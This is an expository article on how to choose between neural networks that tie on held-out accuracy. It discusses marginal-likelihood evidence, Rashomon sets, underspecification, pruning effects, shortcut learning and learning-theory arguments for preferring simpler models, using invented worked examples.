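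A network's output is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If each output weight has a prior variance of 1 and each unit's response is about 1 in size, the output of a network with h units has a standard deviation of √h. With 10,000 units the standard deviation is 100, so the prior makes very large outputs likely. If the variance of each weight is 1/h instead, the standard deviation stays at 1 at any width. With Gaussian priors, the distribution over functions then approaches a limit, called a Gaussian process, as the width goes to infinity.

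When the prior distribution over functions converges as a network widens, the evidence converges too, because it is the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels. The number of parameters can therefore grow without limit with almost no further reduction in the evidence. The evidence can still be higher for ten units than for a million if the limiting prior suits the task badly, but it does not generally favor networks with fewer units.

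Neal's result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, which he computed by sampling, not to the single trained network that most people use. Consistent with this, Cheng and Spiegel found that averaging removed the pronounced double-descent peak. The infinite limit is also useful in practice because it makes the evidence much easier to approximate, and the bound that Zhang and Louis favored relies on this limit.

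### Evidence for modern image networks

Interest in using evidence to choose architectures revived when Alexander Immer and colleagues adapted the Laplace approximation to deep networks in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021). Their method updates the prior during training and needs only slightly more computation. They concluded that even approximate evidence, computed from the training data alone, reflects a model's quality. This would be useful when labels are scarce, since no one would have to set aside a validation set.

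Lotfi and colleagues rebuilt their architecture comparison and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared each network's approximate evidence with its test accuracy. They repeated this with several fixed values of the prior precision (α in the formula above).

With a prior precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell, the correlation weakened and then became negative, so at 0.001 networks with higher evidence tended to be less accurate. Test accuracy hardly depended on the precision, so using a weak prior would have nearly reversed the choice of architecture even though the networks had barely changed.

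This is easy to reproduce with the Laplace formula. In the invented example, suppose the data firmly determine 8,000 directions in the middle network and 8,200 in the large one, and that each direction adds 4 nats to minus the log evidence when α is 1. Reducing α to 0.01 adds another ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats, per direction. The table gives minus the log evidence without the small term for the size of the weights.

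| Invented example | Middle network (nats) | Large network (nats) | Higher evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 33,000 | 32,850 | Large, by 150 nats |
| α = 0.01 | 51,421 | 51,731 | Middle, by 310 nats |

Taken literally, the first row gives odds of 10^65 to 1 for the large network, and the second gives odds of more than 10^134 to 1 against it. The training losses are the same in both rows, and the predictions would be almost the same too, because the directions are so well determined. Odds of this size don't show how reliable the ranking is, because a small error in the penalty per direction can reverse it.

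One remedy is to use the evidence to choose the prior as well, as Immer and colleagues did. Lotfi and colleagues found that this made the correlation positive over all 25 networks. With one precision for the whole network, however, the correlation was positive overall only because the set included residual networks, and it remained negative among the plain convolutional networks. Setting a separate precision for each layer gave a higher correlation, much as MacKay had found with his three groups. However, nobody knows in advance how many precisions are enough.

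Adding more settings also brings back overfitting. A prior concentrated on weights that memorize the training labels would give those labels a probability close to one, which is nearly the highest evidence possible, however badly the network did on new images. Lotfi and colleagues produced a milder version with a Gaussian process whose average prediction was set by a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They tuned the network by maximizing the evidence on 50 points, and the result fitted those points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.

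Some formal guarantees get stronger as the evidence rises, but they hold only for a model fixed before seeing the data. Comparing a short list of models weakens them only slightly, but gradient-based tuning of continuous settings searches infinitely many models, so the guarantees no longer apply.

### When a good prior is not the question

Lotfi and colleagues do not regard the evidence's sensitivity to the prior as a defect, because the evidence measures how probable the labels were under that prior. The evidence is therefore suitable for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit in the early twentieth century. Someone choosing a trained network has a different aim, since predictions will come only from the distribution after training.

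They show the difference with 100 data points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. One model allowed all nine frequencies, and the other allowed only the first three. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. These values give odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favor of the three-frequency model, even though it could not represent the true function. The nine-frequency model was predicting better after about 50 points, but its total log evidence did not overtake the other model's until 297 points. Van Erven and colleagues described the same kind of delay for code lengths.

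The prior was again responsible. It allowed high frequencies to be as strong as low ones, although they were much weaker in the true function. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that matched these weaker high frequencies, its evidence rose to about the level of the simple model, while its fit to the 100 points hardly changed. So low evidence can be a reason to correct the prior instead of rejecting the architecture. They knew the right prior for the waves because they had generated the data, but no one knows the right prior for the weights of an image network.

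They also trained six well-known image architectures on subsets of CIFAR-10 from 250 to 45,000 images. The approximate evidence correlated positively with the test log-likelihood on small subsets and negatively on large ones, and it heavily penalized networks with many parameters. GoogLeNet, with 6.2 million parameters, was more accurate than the 11.2-million-parameter ResNet-18 with less data but less accurate with more. This is some evidence against Bornschein and colleagues' conjecture that large architectures keep the same accuracy ranking as the training set grows. However, the accuracies came from averaging 20 samples from a rough Laplace approximation, which may have affected the two designs differently.

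### Dropping the early predictions

Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial fix, the conditional marginal likelihood. It uses the same sum of forecasts but drops the terms for the first labels, which test the prior more than the trained model:

log P(dₘ, …, dₙ | d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

The image networks were trained on 80% of the training data. Another 5% was used to adjust the spread of the approximate posterior, and the log probability was computed for the remaining 15%. In the invented example, the 50,000 training images would be split into 40,000, 2,500 and 7,500. The calculation uses only the network's predictions, so the number of parameters does not appear in it.

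The conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision tested, on both datasets. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and calibrating them with a temperature improved the correlation. Estimating the score by sampling instead of with the Laplace approximation gave similar results.

The conditional score seems to add little to validation, which also trains on one part of the data and scores the predictions on another. The remaining difference is that the conditional score updates on each held-out label before predicting the next. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, the posterior consists of two equally plausible networks. The first gives two held-out labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the two networks separately for each label gives 0.5 each time,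 for a product of 0.25. The joint probability of the labels is only 0.09, because seeing the first label shifts belief towards the second network, which then predicts the second label badly.

Someone who trains a network once and uses it on one image after another needs the first calculation, which is ordinary validation with averaged predictions. In Lotfi and colleagues' comparison, that validation loss also ranked networks in broadly the right order. The validation loss of single trained networks did worse, and its correlation had the wrong sign when the prior was weak. They suggest this is because single networks are more overconfident. If so, averaging or calibrating the predictions may account for much of the advantage.

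Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that the conditional score can fail in the same way as the full evidence. It still adds up predictions made at different stages of learning, so a model that starts with a better prior can score higher than one that ends up closer to the truth and generalizes better. With unlimited data the conflict disappears, but Kirsch warns that a "low" amount of data "can still be a lot". He demonstrates the failure on a simple two-class problem, which shows that it is possible but not how often it happens with image networks. Holding back a smaller share of the labels should reduce this risk, and it also brings the score even closer to validation.

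The 7,500 held-out images could be more useful than the conditional score itself for breaking the tie between the invented middle and large networks. Combining them with the 5,000 validation images would allow a paired comparison on 12,500 images. If training both networks on only 40,000 images left the gap of 0.4 percentage points and the rate of disagreement unchanged, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the 5% test.

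## Networks that tie on held-out data but differ in use

Two networks that tie on validation error may still make mistakes on different images, or respond differently when the images change. These differences can matter more than a fraction of a point of accuracy. The evidence does not support a general rule that the simpler network is safer to deploy.

### Equal error, different mistakes

Two classifiers that each get 6% of images wrong could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 12%. In the invented example, the middle and large networks split on 200 validation images, with one right and the other wrong. Both are wrong on another 210, where they may give different wrong labels. They therefore disagree on 4.0% to 8.2% of the images, although their error rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

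Many different models can be about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. One model in the set can misclassify an input that another gets right, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) explains. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity, the share of inputs that receive conflicting labels from models in the set, and found values of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy.

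These disagreements matter most when the models are used to make decisions about people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a model that denies someone a loan when an equally accurate model would have approved it. Having fewer parameters would not be a good reason to give the applicant for using the first model.

### Identical training, different behavior

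Networks can differ in this way even when they have the same architecture. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with equally good held-out scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same weights, which had been trained on another huge set of images.

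They then ran stress tests to check behavior that ordinary held-out data does not cover. Some used ImageNet validation images, artificially damaged at the highest setting. Another used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in parentheses, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
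|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet validation | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Validation accuracy had a weak, possibly zero, correlation with accuracy on the damaged images, so it was little help in finding the better networks. On average, two of the ResNets disagreed on 16% of ordinary validation images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

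All 50 ResNets have the same number of parameters, so a parameter count gives no reason to choose one over another. BiT is larger and did better on every test, but its extra training data could explain that. It also varied more than ResNet-50 on three of the five stress tests, so neither size nor extra data removed the variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data that would affect every network. One such flaw appeared in an earlier study, where a skin cancer classifier relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network that classifies those training images as accurately as possible will use the ink. With underspecification, the training data allow both good and bad solutions, and the seed affects which one training finds.

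They found similar variation in medical networks. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. Calibration measures how closely a network's stated probabilities match how often the disease is present. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within some skin types. For one type, with 798 test cases, the variation was more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

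### What pruning changes

Pruning a network's weights is a more direct test of whether a smaller network can replace a larger one. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. They checked whether the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes differed from the overall average change, and counted the images for which the 30 networks' most common prediction had changed.

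| Network | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

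With half the weights removed, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The classes that did worse than average lost far more, on average, than the others gained.

However, the smaller counts are weak evidence. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance. Storing weights in 16 bits should hardly change a network, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images were flagged, probably in large part because of ordinary variation between training runs. Removing 30% of the weights had little more effect. Heavier pruning had clear effects, but overall accuracy was also falling, and at 90% the networks were no longer close to a tie.

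Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less selective harm than pruning. Quantization does look safer for someone who needs to save a given amount of storage. Using 8-bit weights cuts storage by 75%, while pruning 70% of the weights cuts it by at most 70% and affected 372 classes. The conclusion is not obvious at equal accuracy, since 8-bit weights affected more classes than pruning 30% of the weights did.

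The original network correctly classified only 40% of a sample of the affected images, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged the given label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. Some of the affected images have no single right answer, so a change in the predicted label is not always a new mistake.

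Heavy pruning also made networks more fragile. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5% of its original value on ordinary images, but by 40% on images with one kind of speckled noise. Pruning had less effect on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the invented example. One of its ten classes changed significantly at 30% and 50% pruning, and two did at 90%.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that pruning disproportionately affected celebrity portraits with rare attributes. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate another model, can have mixed effects. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), the largest gap between racial groups in true-positive or false-positive rates widened from 0.431 to 0.490, while the gap between men and women narrowed from 0.093 to 0.080. A racial group needed only 20 test cases to be included, so some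 groups may have been very small, and part of the change in the racial gap could be due to chance.

These results concern networks shrunk during or after training. They do not show that an architecture designed to be small, like the invented middle network, would lose accuracy on the same kinds of images.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A network can also be simple because it uses a simple rule, and this can be a weakness however many parameters it has. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and those in the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly.

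Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy on images that each contained a photograph and a digit, but they used only the digit. Their accuracy didn't change when the photographs were shuffled among the images, and it fell to chance when the digits were shuffled. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone. Ordinary validation images would not reveal the problem, because a network that used only the digit would classify them all correctly.

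The preference for simple features can also raise the error on data from the original source. In another experiment, one feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single threshold. Each of the other features predicted it perfectly but required six thresholds, because the two classes alternated across seven bands. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was present, they relied on it and reached only 94.0% to 94.9%. Network size had little effect over a range of about 5,000 to 106,000 parameters.

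Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to show the effect, and features in real data are rarely so easy to separate. Real data do contain shortcuts, though, such as the background in photographs of birds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that choosing settings by validation accuracy produced networks that relied heavily on such shortcuts and did badly on the groups where the shortcut failed. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple functions can widen the gaps between groups even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut.

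Description length helps explain when a network will use a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (extra bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the true probabilities. Consider three hypothetical rules for classifying birds.

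| Hypothetical rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 500 | 0.30 |
| Shape of the bird | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| Shape plus details of each photographer's equipment | 20,000 | 0 |

With fewer than 10,000 examples, the background rule gives the shortest total description, counting the bits for both the rule and the labels. The shape rule takes 2,500 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label, so it overtakes the background rule at 10,000 examples and gives the shortest total up to 340,000. Beyond that, the third rule gives the shortest total, although it would fail on pictures from a new photographer. A preference for simplicity is therefore harmful below 10,000 examples, because it selects the background rule, but protective between 10,000 and 340,000, because it excludes the third rule.

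Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with added colors and small watermarks. They estimated the length of each rule from the regret of a prequential code and predicted the training-set size at which networks would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. The real networks switched gradually, and the features were artificial, but the result is a reason for caution about using description length as a criterion, because with too little data the shortest description of the labels may be a shortcut.

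### The case for simple models

The Rashomon sets that make disagreement possible also provide the main argument for simple models. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of a family of models, by volume, whose training loss is close to the lowest in the family. If this set of good models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. For example, a large enough neighborhood around a complicated polynomial contains lower-degree polynomials that make almost the same predictions. The proof requires that the simpler family can approximate the larger one well.

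They examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. As the model family grew, the training error of its best model first fell while the ratio stayed level or rose. Then the error leveled off and the ratio fell. This pattern appeared in all 52 datasets, and the turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

Noise helps explain why simple models often do well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that random variation in the labels makes complicated models generalize worse, so analysts turn to simpler families, in which a larger share of the models performs well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted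 sum. With the simple model, power engineers could also see what it was doing and help correct the data.

This argument has limited application to image networks. Rudin contrasts noisy problems with computer vision and language, where the input largely determines the label and very complex networks dominate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) excludes noise-free labels generated by a complicated function from the argument. The distinction between noisy and noise-free problems is not sharp, since the people in Hooker and colleagues' study judged that even 9% of the unaffected ImageNet images had wrong or inadequate labels. But the experiments on the 52 datasets did not use neural networks, and random sampling cannot measure a large network's Rashomon ratio or its evidence.

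The theory also doesn't settle whether the smaller of two tied networks is safer. It gives a reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists, but someone choosing between them has already found one. Rudin thinks simple models are safer because people can read and check them. Hers fit on a sheet of paper, but the invented middle network has 270,000 parameters, so it is hardly more readable than the large one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) restricts training to networks that people can interpret, rather than choosing a small one afterwards.

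Even for tabular data, it matters which kind of simplicity one means. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual ReLU units with ones adapted to each dataset. On 16 tabular datasets, this generally improved networks by letting them learn more complex functions. The result does not necessarily contradict Rudin, because a small decision tree is simple by her standard even if a slight change in one input abruptly changes its prediction, while Teney and colleagues count such sensitivity as complexity. For ordinary image classification, they found the standard preference for simple functions close to optimal, but not when the data contained shortcuts.

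### Recent evidence on size and changed data

Studies from 2025 and 2026 do not show that smaller networks are generally safer, and several slightly favour larger ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually changing images, found larger models more robust. This was partly because they were more accurate on ordinary images, an advantage that is absent when two networks tie. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) found that wider fully connected networks classified more stably on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training length affected this result, but the trend held when all widths had the same amount of training.

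Other results suggest that a network's size matters less than how it is trained. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested networks on photographs of land and water birds, most of which showed the bird against a matching background. Ordinary networks classified 88.8% of all images correctly, but only 32.2% in the group where their accuracy was lowest. Using a 152-layer network instead of a 50-layer one did not help.

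Li and colleagues also trained generative classifiers, which learn what the images in each class look like and choose the class that best explains a new image. On a task of recognizing blond hair, the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 91.2%, close to the ordinary network's 92.4%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 69.4%, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary network. The generative image model was far larger. In a text experiment that gave both methods the same architecture and parameter count, the generative classifier was still more accurate on the worst group (61.4% compared with 35.7%), but its overall accuracy was almost 12 points lower.

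The mix of training examples can matter as much. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), six of eight two-layer configurations failed with every seed to generalize beyond a shortcut when the data were balanced so that the shortcut was no better than chance. With other mixes, 77% to 93% of seeds succeeded on three of the four tasks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links both properties to the learning rate. If the learning rate produces both, the more compressible of two trained networks may be more robust because of how it was trained, rather than because it is compressible.

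Size also does not reliably predict how much results vary between training runs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) compared larger and smaller image classifiers of the same design. The smaller model had the lower standard deviation in 17 comparisons and the larger one in 9, but the larger model had fewer outliers in 14 comparisons and the smaller one in 6. None of these differences was statistically significant.

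### Tests to run on tied networks

Since simplicity does not settle which network is safer, the chooser should test the tied networks on what they will face in use.

It helps to compare the networks within each class and within other groups that matter, such as camera type or background, because a class average can hide a failure on water birds photographed on land. In the invented example, each class has 500 validation images. If the middle and large networks disagree on 4% of these, with only one of them right each time, their error counts must differ by about 9 images, or 1.8 points, to pass the 5% test. Testing ten classes this way has about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per class avoids most false alarms but requires a difference of about 13 images. Smaller groups usually need extra labelled examples.

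Shifted test data ideally consists of images from a new place, camera or period. If those aren't available, researchers can blur, pixelate or darken the validation images, which needs no new labels. They can check for a suspected shortcut by shuffling that part of the image between examples, as Shah and colleagues did with the digits. A comparison of architectures needs several seeds. If accuracy varied between seeds by 2.4 points, as it did for ResNet-50 on pixelated images, then with five seeds per architecture the averages would have to differ by roughly 3 points or more to mean much.

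To check a network's calibration, we can group its predictions by their stated probability and measure how often each group is right. For example, about 90% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.9 should be correct. This check is worth repeating on the shifted data, because the eye-disease networks looked alike until they were tested on images from a new camera. A temperature chosen on familiar images may not correct the probabilities on new ones.

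**Disagreement between seeds.** Two copies of the same architecture trained from different seeds can label some images differently, and how often they do is a baseline for judging the disagreement between architectures. If two copies of the invented middle network disagree on 6% of images, and a middle and a large network also disagree on 6%, changing the architecture affects the labels of individual images no more than changing the seed does. The images on which copies disagree are also good ones for a person to check.

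As with validation scores, anyone choosing between the networks should decide in advance which of these results will determine the choice. Someone who uses a set of shifted images to pick the best of ten trained copies needs fresh shifted images to estimate how well that copy will do.

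## What justifies preferring the simpler network

The best-developed reason to expect the simpler of two tied networks to predict better comes from statistical learning theory, the study of when error on training data is a good guide to error on new data. This argument favors low-capacity architectures, but large networks do not meet its conditions. A newer argument, based on the functions that training tends to find, can favor the larger architecture.

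### The argument from capacity

Sterkenburg sets out the classical argument for problems with two classes:

1. Take one classifier, fixed before anyone collects the training data. As the data grow, its training error approaches its true error, which is its error rate on new examples from the same source.
2. Training chooses a classifier after seeing the data, and in a large family some classifiers will have a low training error by luck. A guarantee about the chosen one must therefore cover the whole family at once. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier's training error must be within ε of its true error.
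3. For large enough samples, this guarantee holds for every possible source of data if the family's capacity is finite, and only then. The measure of capacity is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².
4. When the guarantee holds, the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error at most 2ε above the lowest in the family. One ε covers the difference between its own two errors, and the other covers the same difference for the family's best classifier.

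For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3. Lines can separate any three points that don't lie in a row in all eight possible ways, but there is no set of four points that they can separate in all 16 ways. Doubling d roughly doubles the data needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

The reason to choose a low-capacity family is therefore to get a reliable guarantee. Sterkenburg stresses that this does not assume that the truth is simple. If the true pattern is complicated, a simple family will fit the training data badly, and the high training error will show this. The guarantee does not ensure a low error, because even the best classifier in a small family may be poor. Whoever chooses the family still has to use what they know about the problem to avoid one that is too small.

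The argument also concerns the family of classifiers rather than the trained network. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 classifiers in advance, each of which labels every possible image at random with one of ten classes. These classifiers are about as complicated as classifiers can be. But because there are only 1,000 of them, 50,000 training images are enough to give a 95% chance that every one has a training error within about 1 percentage point of its true error. For these random classifiers, both errors are about 90%. A family of 1,000 short rules gets the same guarantee.

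As Sterkenburg reports, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that simplicity was "only incidental" to such results, and that any equally small set of hypotheses would have done as well. Simple hypotheses often form small sets only because there are few short descriptions.

### Why the argument does not cover interpolating networks

The theorem is still true, but networks that fit every training label do not meet its conditions. Networks that can memorize random labels have too much capacity for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

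Sterkenburg and colleagues show that no classical generalization guarantee can cover a method that always interpolates noisy data, that is, fits every training label even when some are wrong. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, in both the training data and the new data. No classifier can have a true error below 5%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its generalization gap is at least 5 percentage points, however much data it trains on. The classical guarantee would require that gap to shrink towards zero as the data grow.

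Interpolating networks can still predict well. The guarantee has to hold for every source of data, including the worst, but a rich family can do well on the sources people meet in practice. In the invented example, the middle and large networks probably both have enough capacity to fit random labels. If so, neither has a useful guarantee, and the classical argument gives no reason to expect the middle one to make fewer mistakes.

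### Training tends to find simple functions

The newer argument is that networks that do well on new data have an inductive bias towards simple functions. Many functions fit the same training labels, and most of them would do badly on new data, so a network that does well must have some bias towards the ones that generalise.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to analyze in detail. Each input was a string of seven binary digits, so there were 128 possible inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 answers.

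To see which functions a network favors before training, researchers set the weights of a fully connected network with ten layers of 40 units at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened this preference, even though the architecture stayed the same.

They then trained the network on 64 of the inputs until it got them all right, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training labels. The table compares two versions of the network with a learner that picks one of these functions at random.

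| Learner | Functions it usually found | Error on simple targets | Error on very complex targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for simplicity | Simpler than the target | Lowest | High |
| Weaker preference | More complex than the target | Much higher | High |
| No preference | Any that fit | Same as guessing | Same as guessing |

Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It failed because it didn't offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2^80 times as many functions of 100 bits as of 20 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the two groups are equally likely overall, but if it divides the probability by only 1.74 (2^0.8), the 100-bit group is about 65,000 times as likely.

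Mingard and colleagues also limited capacity directly by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. The error of the learner with no preference for simple functions rose steadily as the limit rose, while the error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity. A strong enough preference for simple functions therefore made it unnecessary to exclude the complex ones.

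This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and accuracy, because the experiment changed the strength of the preference while the architecture and the task stayed the same. However, wider starting weights may affect training in other ways. The evidence from images is less complete because the full calculation was not feasible at that scale. Wider starting weights also led to higher error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they made random networks compute more complex functions.

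Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve one that already does, and they address only the first. Choosing between the invented middle and large networks falls under the second question, since both already generalize well.

### A larger architecture can give a simpler function

If simplicity is judged by the function that training finds, choosing the network with fewer parameters can be a mistake. When a larger architecture can represent every function that a smaller one can, the simplest function it can represent that fits the training data is at least as simple as the smaller architecture's, and may be simpler. The larger architecture is only preferable on this basis if training finds that simpler function.

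In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson recommends using a flexible family of models with a mild preference for simple ones, instead of a small family. He demonstrates this by fitting polynomials with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the total penalty when it multiplies x, but 32,768 when it multiplies x^15. The fitted curve therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, a 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial.

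Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, mixed the outputs of two image networks, with a penalty on the share given to the larger one. GoogLeNet, the smaller network, was better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ViT-B/16 was better on ImageNet. The mixture combined the strengths of both, so nobody had to choose between them for each dataset. But it requires training and running both networks, which defeats the practical purpose of choosing a small one.

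Neither demonstration shows that ordinary training of a larger network finds a simpler function. Wilson argues that it often does, because adding parameters increases the share of weight settings that are flat and compressible, which makes them easier to find. As evidence, he cites the lower effective dimension of wider networks and a result from Goldblum and colleagues on the GPT-3 family of language models. Goldblum's team gave the models number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, generated by the formula (2 + i) × i. The models assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the largest model assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than much smaller ones did.

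The GPT-3 result is only indirect evidence about classifiers. The larger models were also better at predicting text in general, so the comparison does not isolate a preference for simplicity. When Lotfi and colleagues compressed image networks of one design, the wider ones took slightly more bits in total, which is evidence against Wilson's claim that larger networks take less memory to store after training. The invented large network might compute a simpler function than the middle one, but its size does not show this. Someone would have to measure how simple each function is, and the answer could depend on the measure.

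### Simplicity depends on the language

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may favor functions that people call simple, but they object to the assumption that such functions predict better. In the classical theory, the capacity of a family of functions is provably linked to the generalization gap. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, and they argue that the name "simplicity" makes a new assumption look like an established principle.

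The difficulty is again that the length of a description depends on the language. Someone could design a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the invented large network, weights included, while the middle network has to be written out in full. The large network would then be much simpler. This language is contrived, but one still needs a reason to rule it out.

Changing the programming language changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount is small relative to very long descriptions. But if the translator is 10,000 bits long, changing languages can reverse the order of two classifiers whose descriptions differ by a few thousand bits.

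The Occam bound limits the gap between training and test error for a single classifier with a short description, but it does not by itself justify preferring the simpler network, because it holds for any code fixed before seeing the training data. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 bits in one code and 100,000 in another. With 50,000 training images, the bound correctly limits the gap to 8.3 percentage points under the first code and 83 under the second. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the bound is tight only if the code gives short descriptions to functions that fit the data, which depends on the problem.

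The classical argument also needs an assumption about the problem, since a badly chosen family will contain no good classifier. But a bad choice of family shows up as a high training error. An interpolating network has no training errors whether or not simple functions suit the problem, so a mistaken preference for simplicity can be detected only by testing the network on held-out data.

### Are real problems simple in the right way?

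One way to close the gap is to assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's proposal that it is a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this simplicity then cannot be assumed to explain that success.

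A more modest suggestion is that people make data simple when they collect and organize it. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose small pictures each belong to one of ten familiar classes, but less so for internet text, which nobody arranged to be easy to learn.

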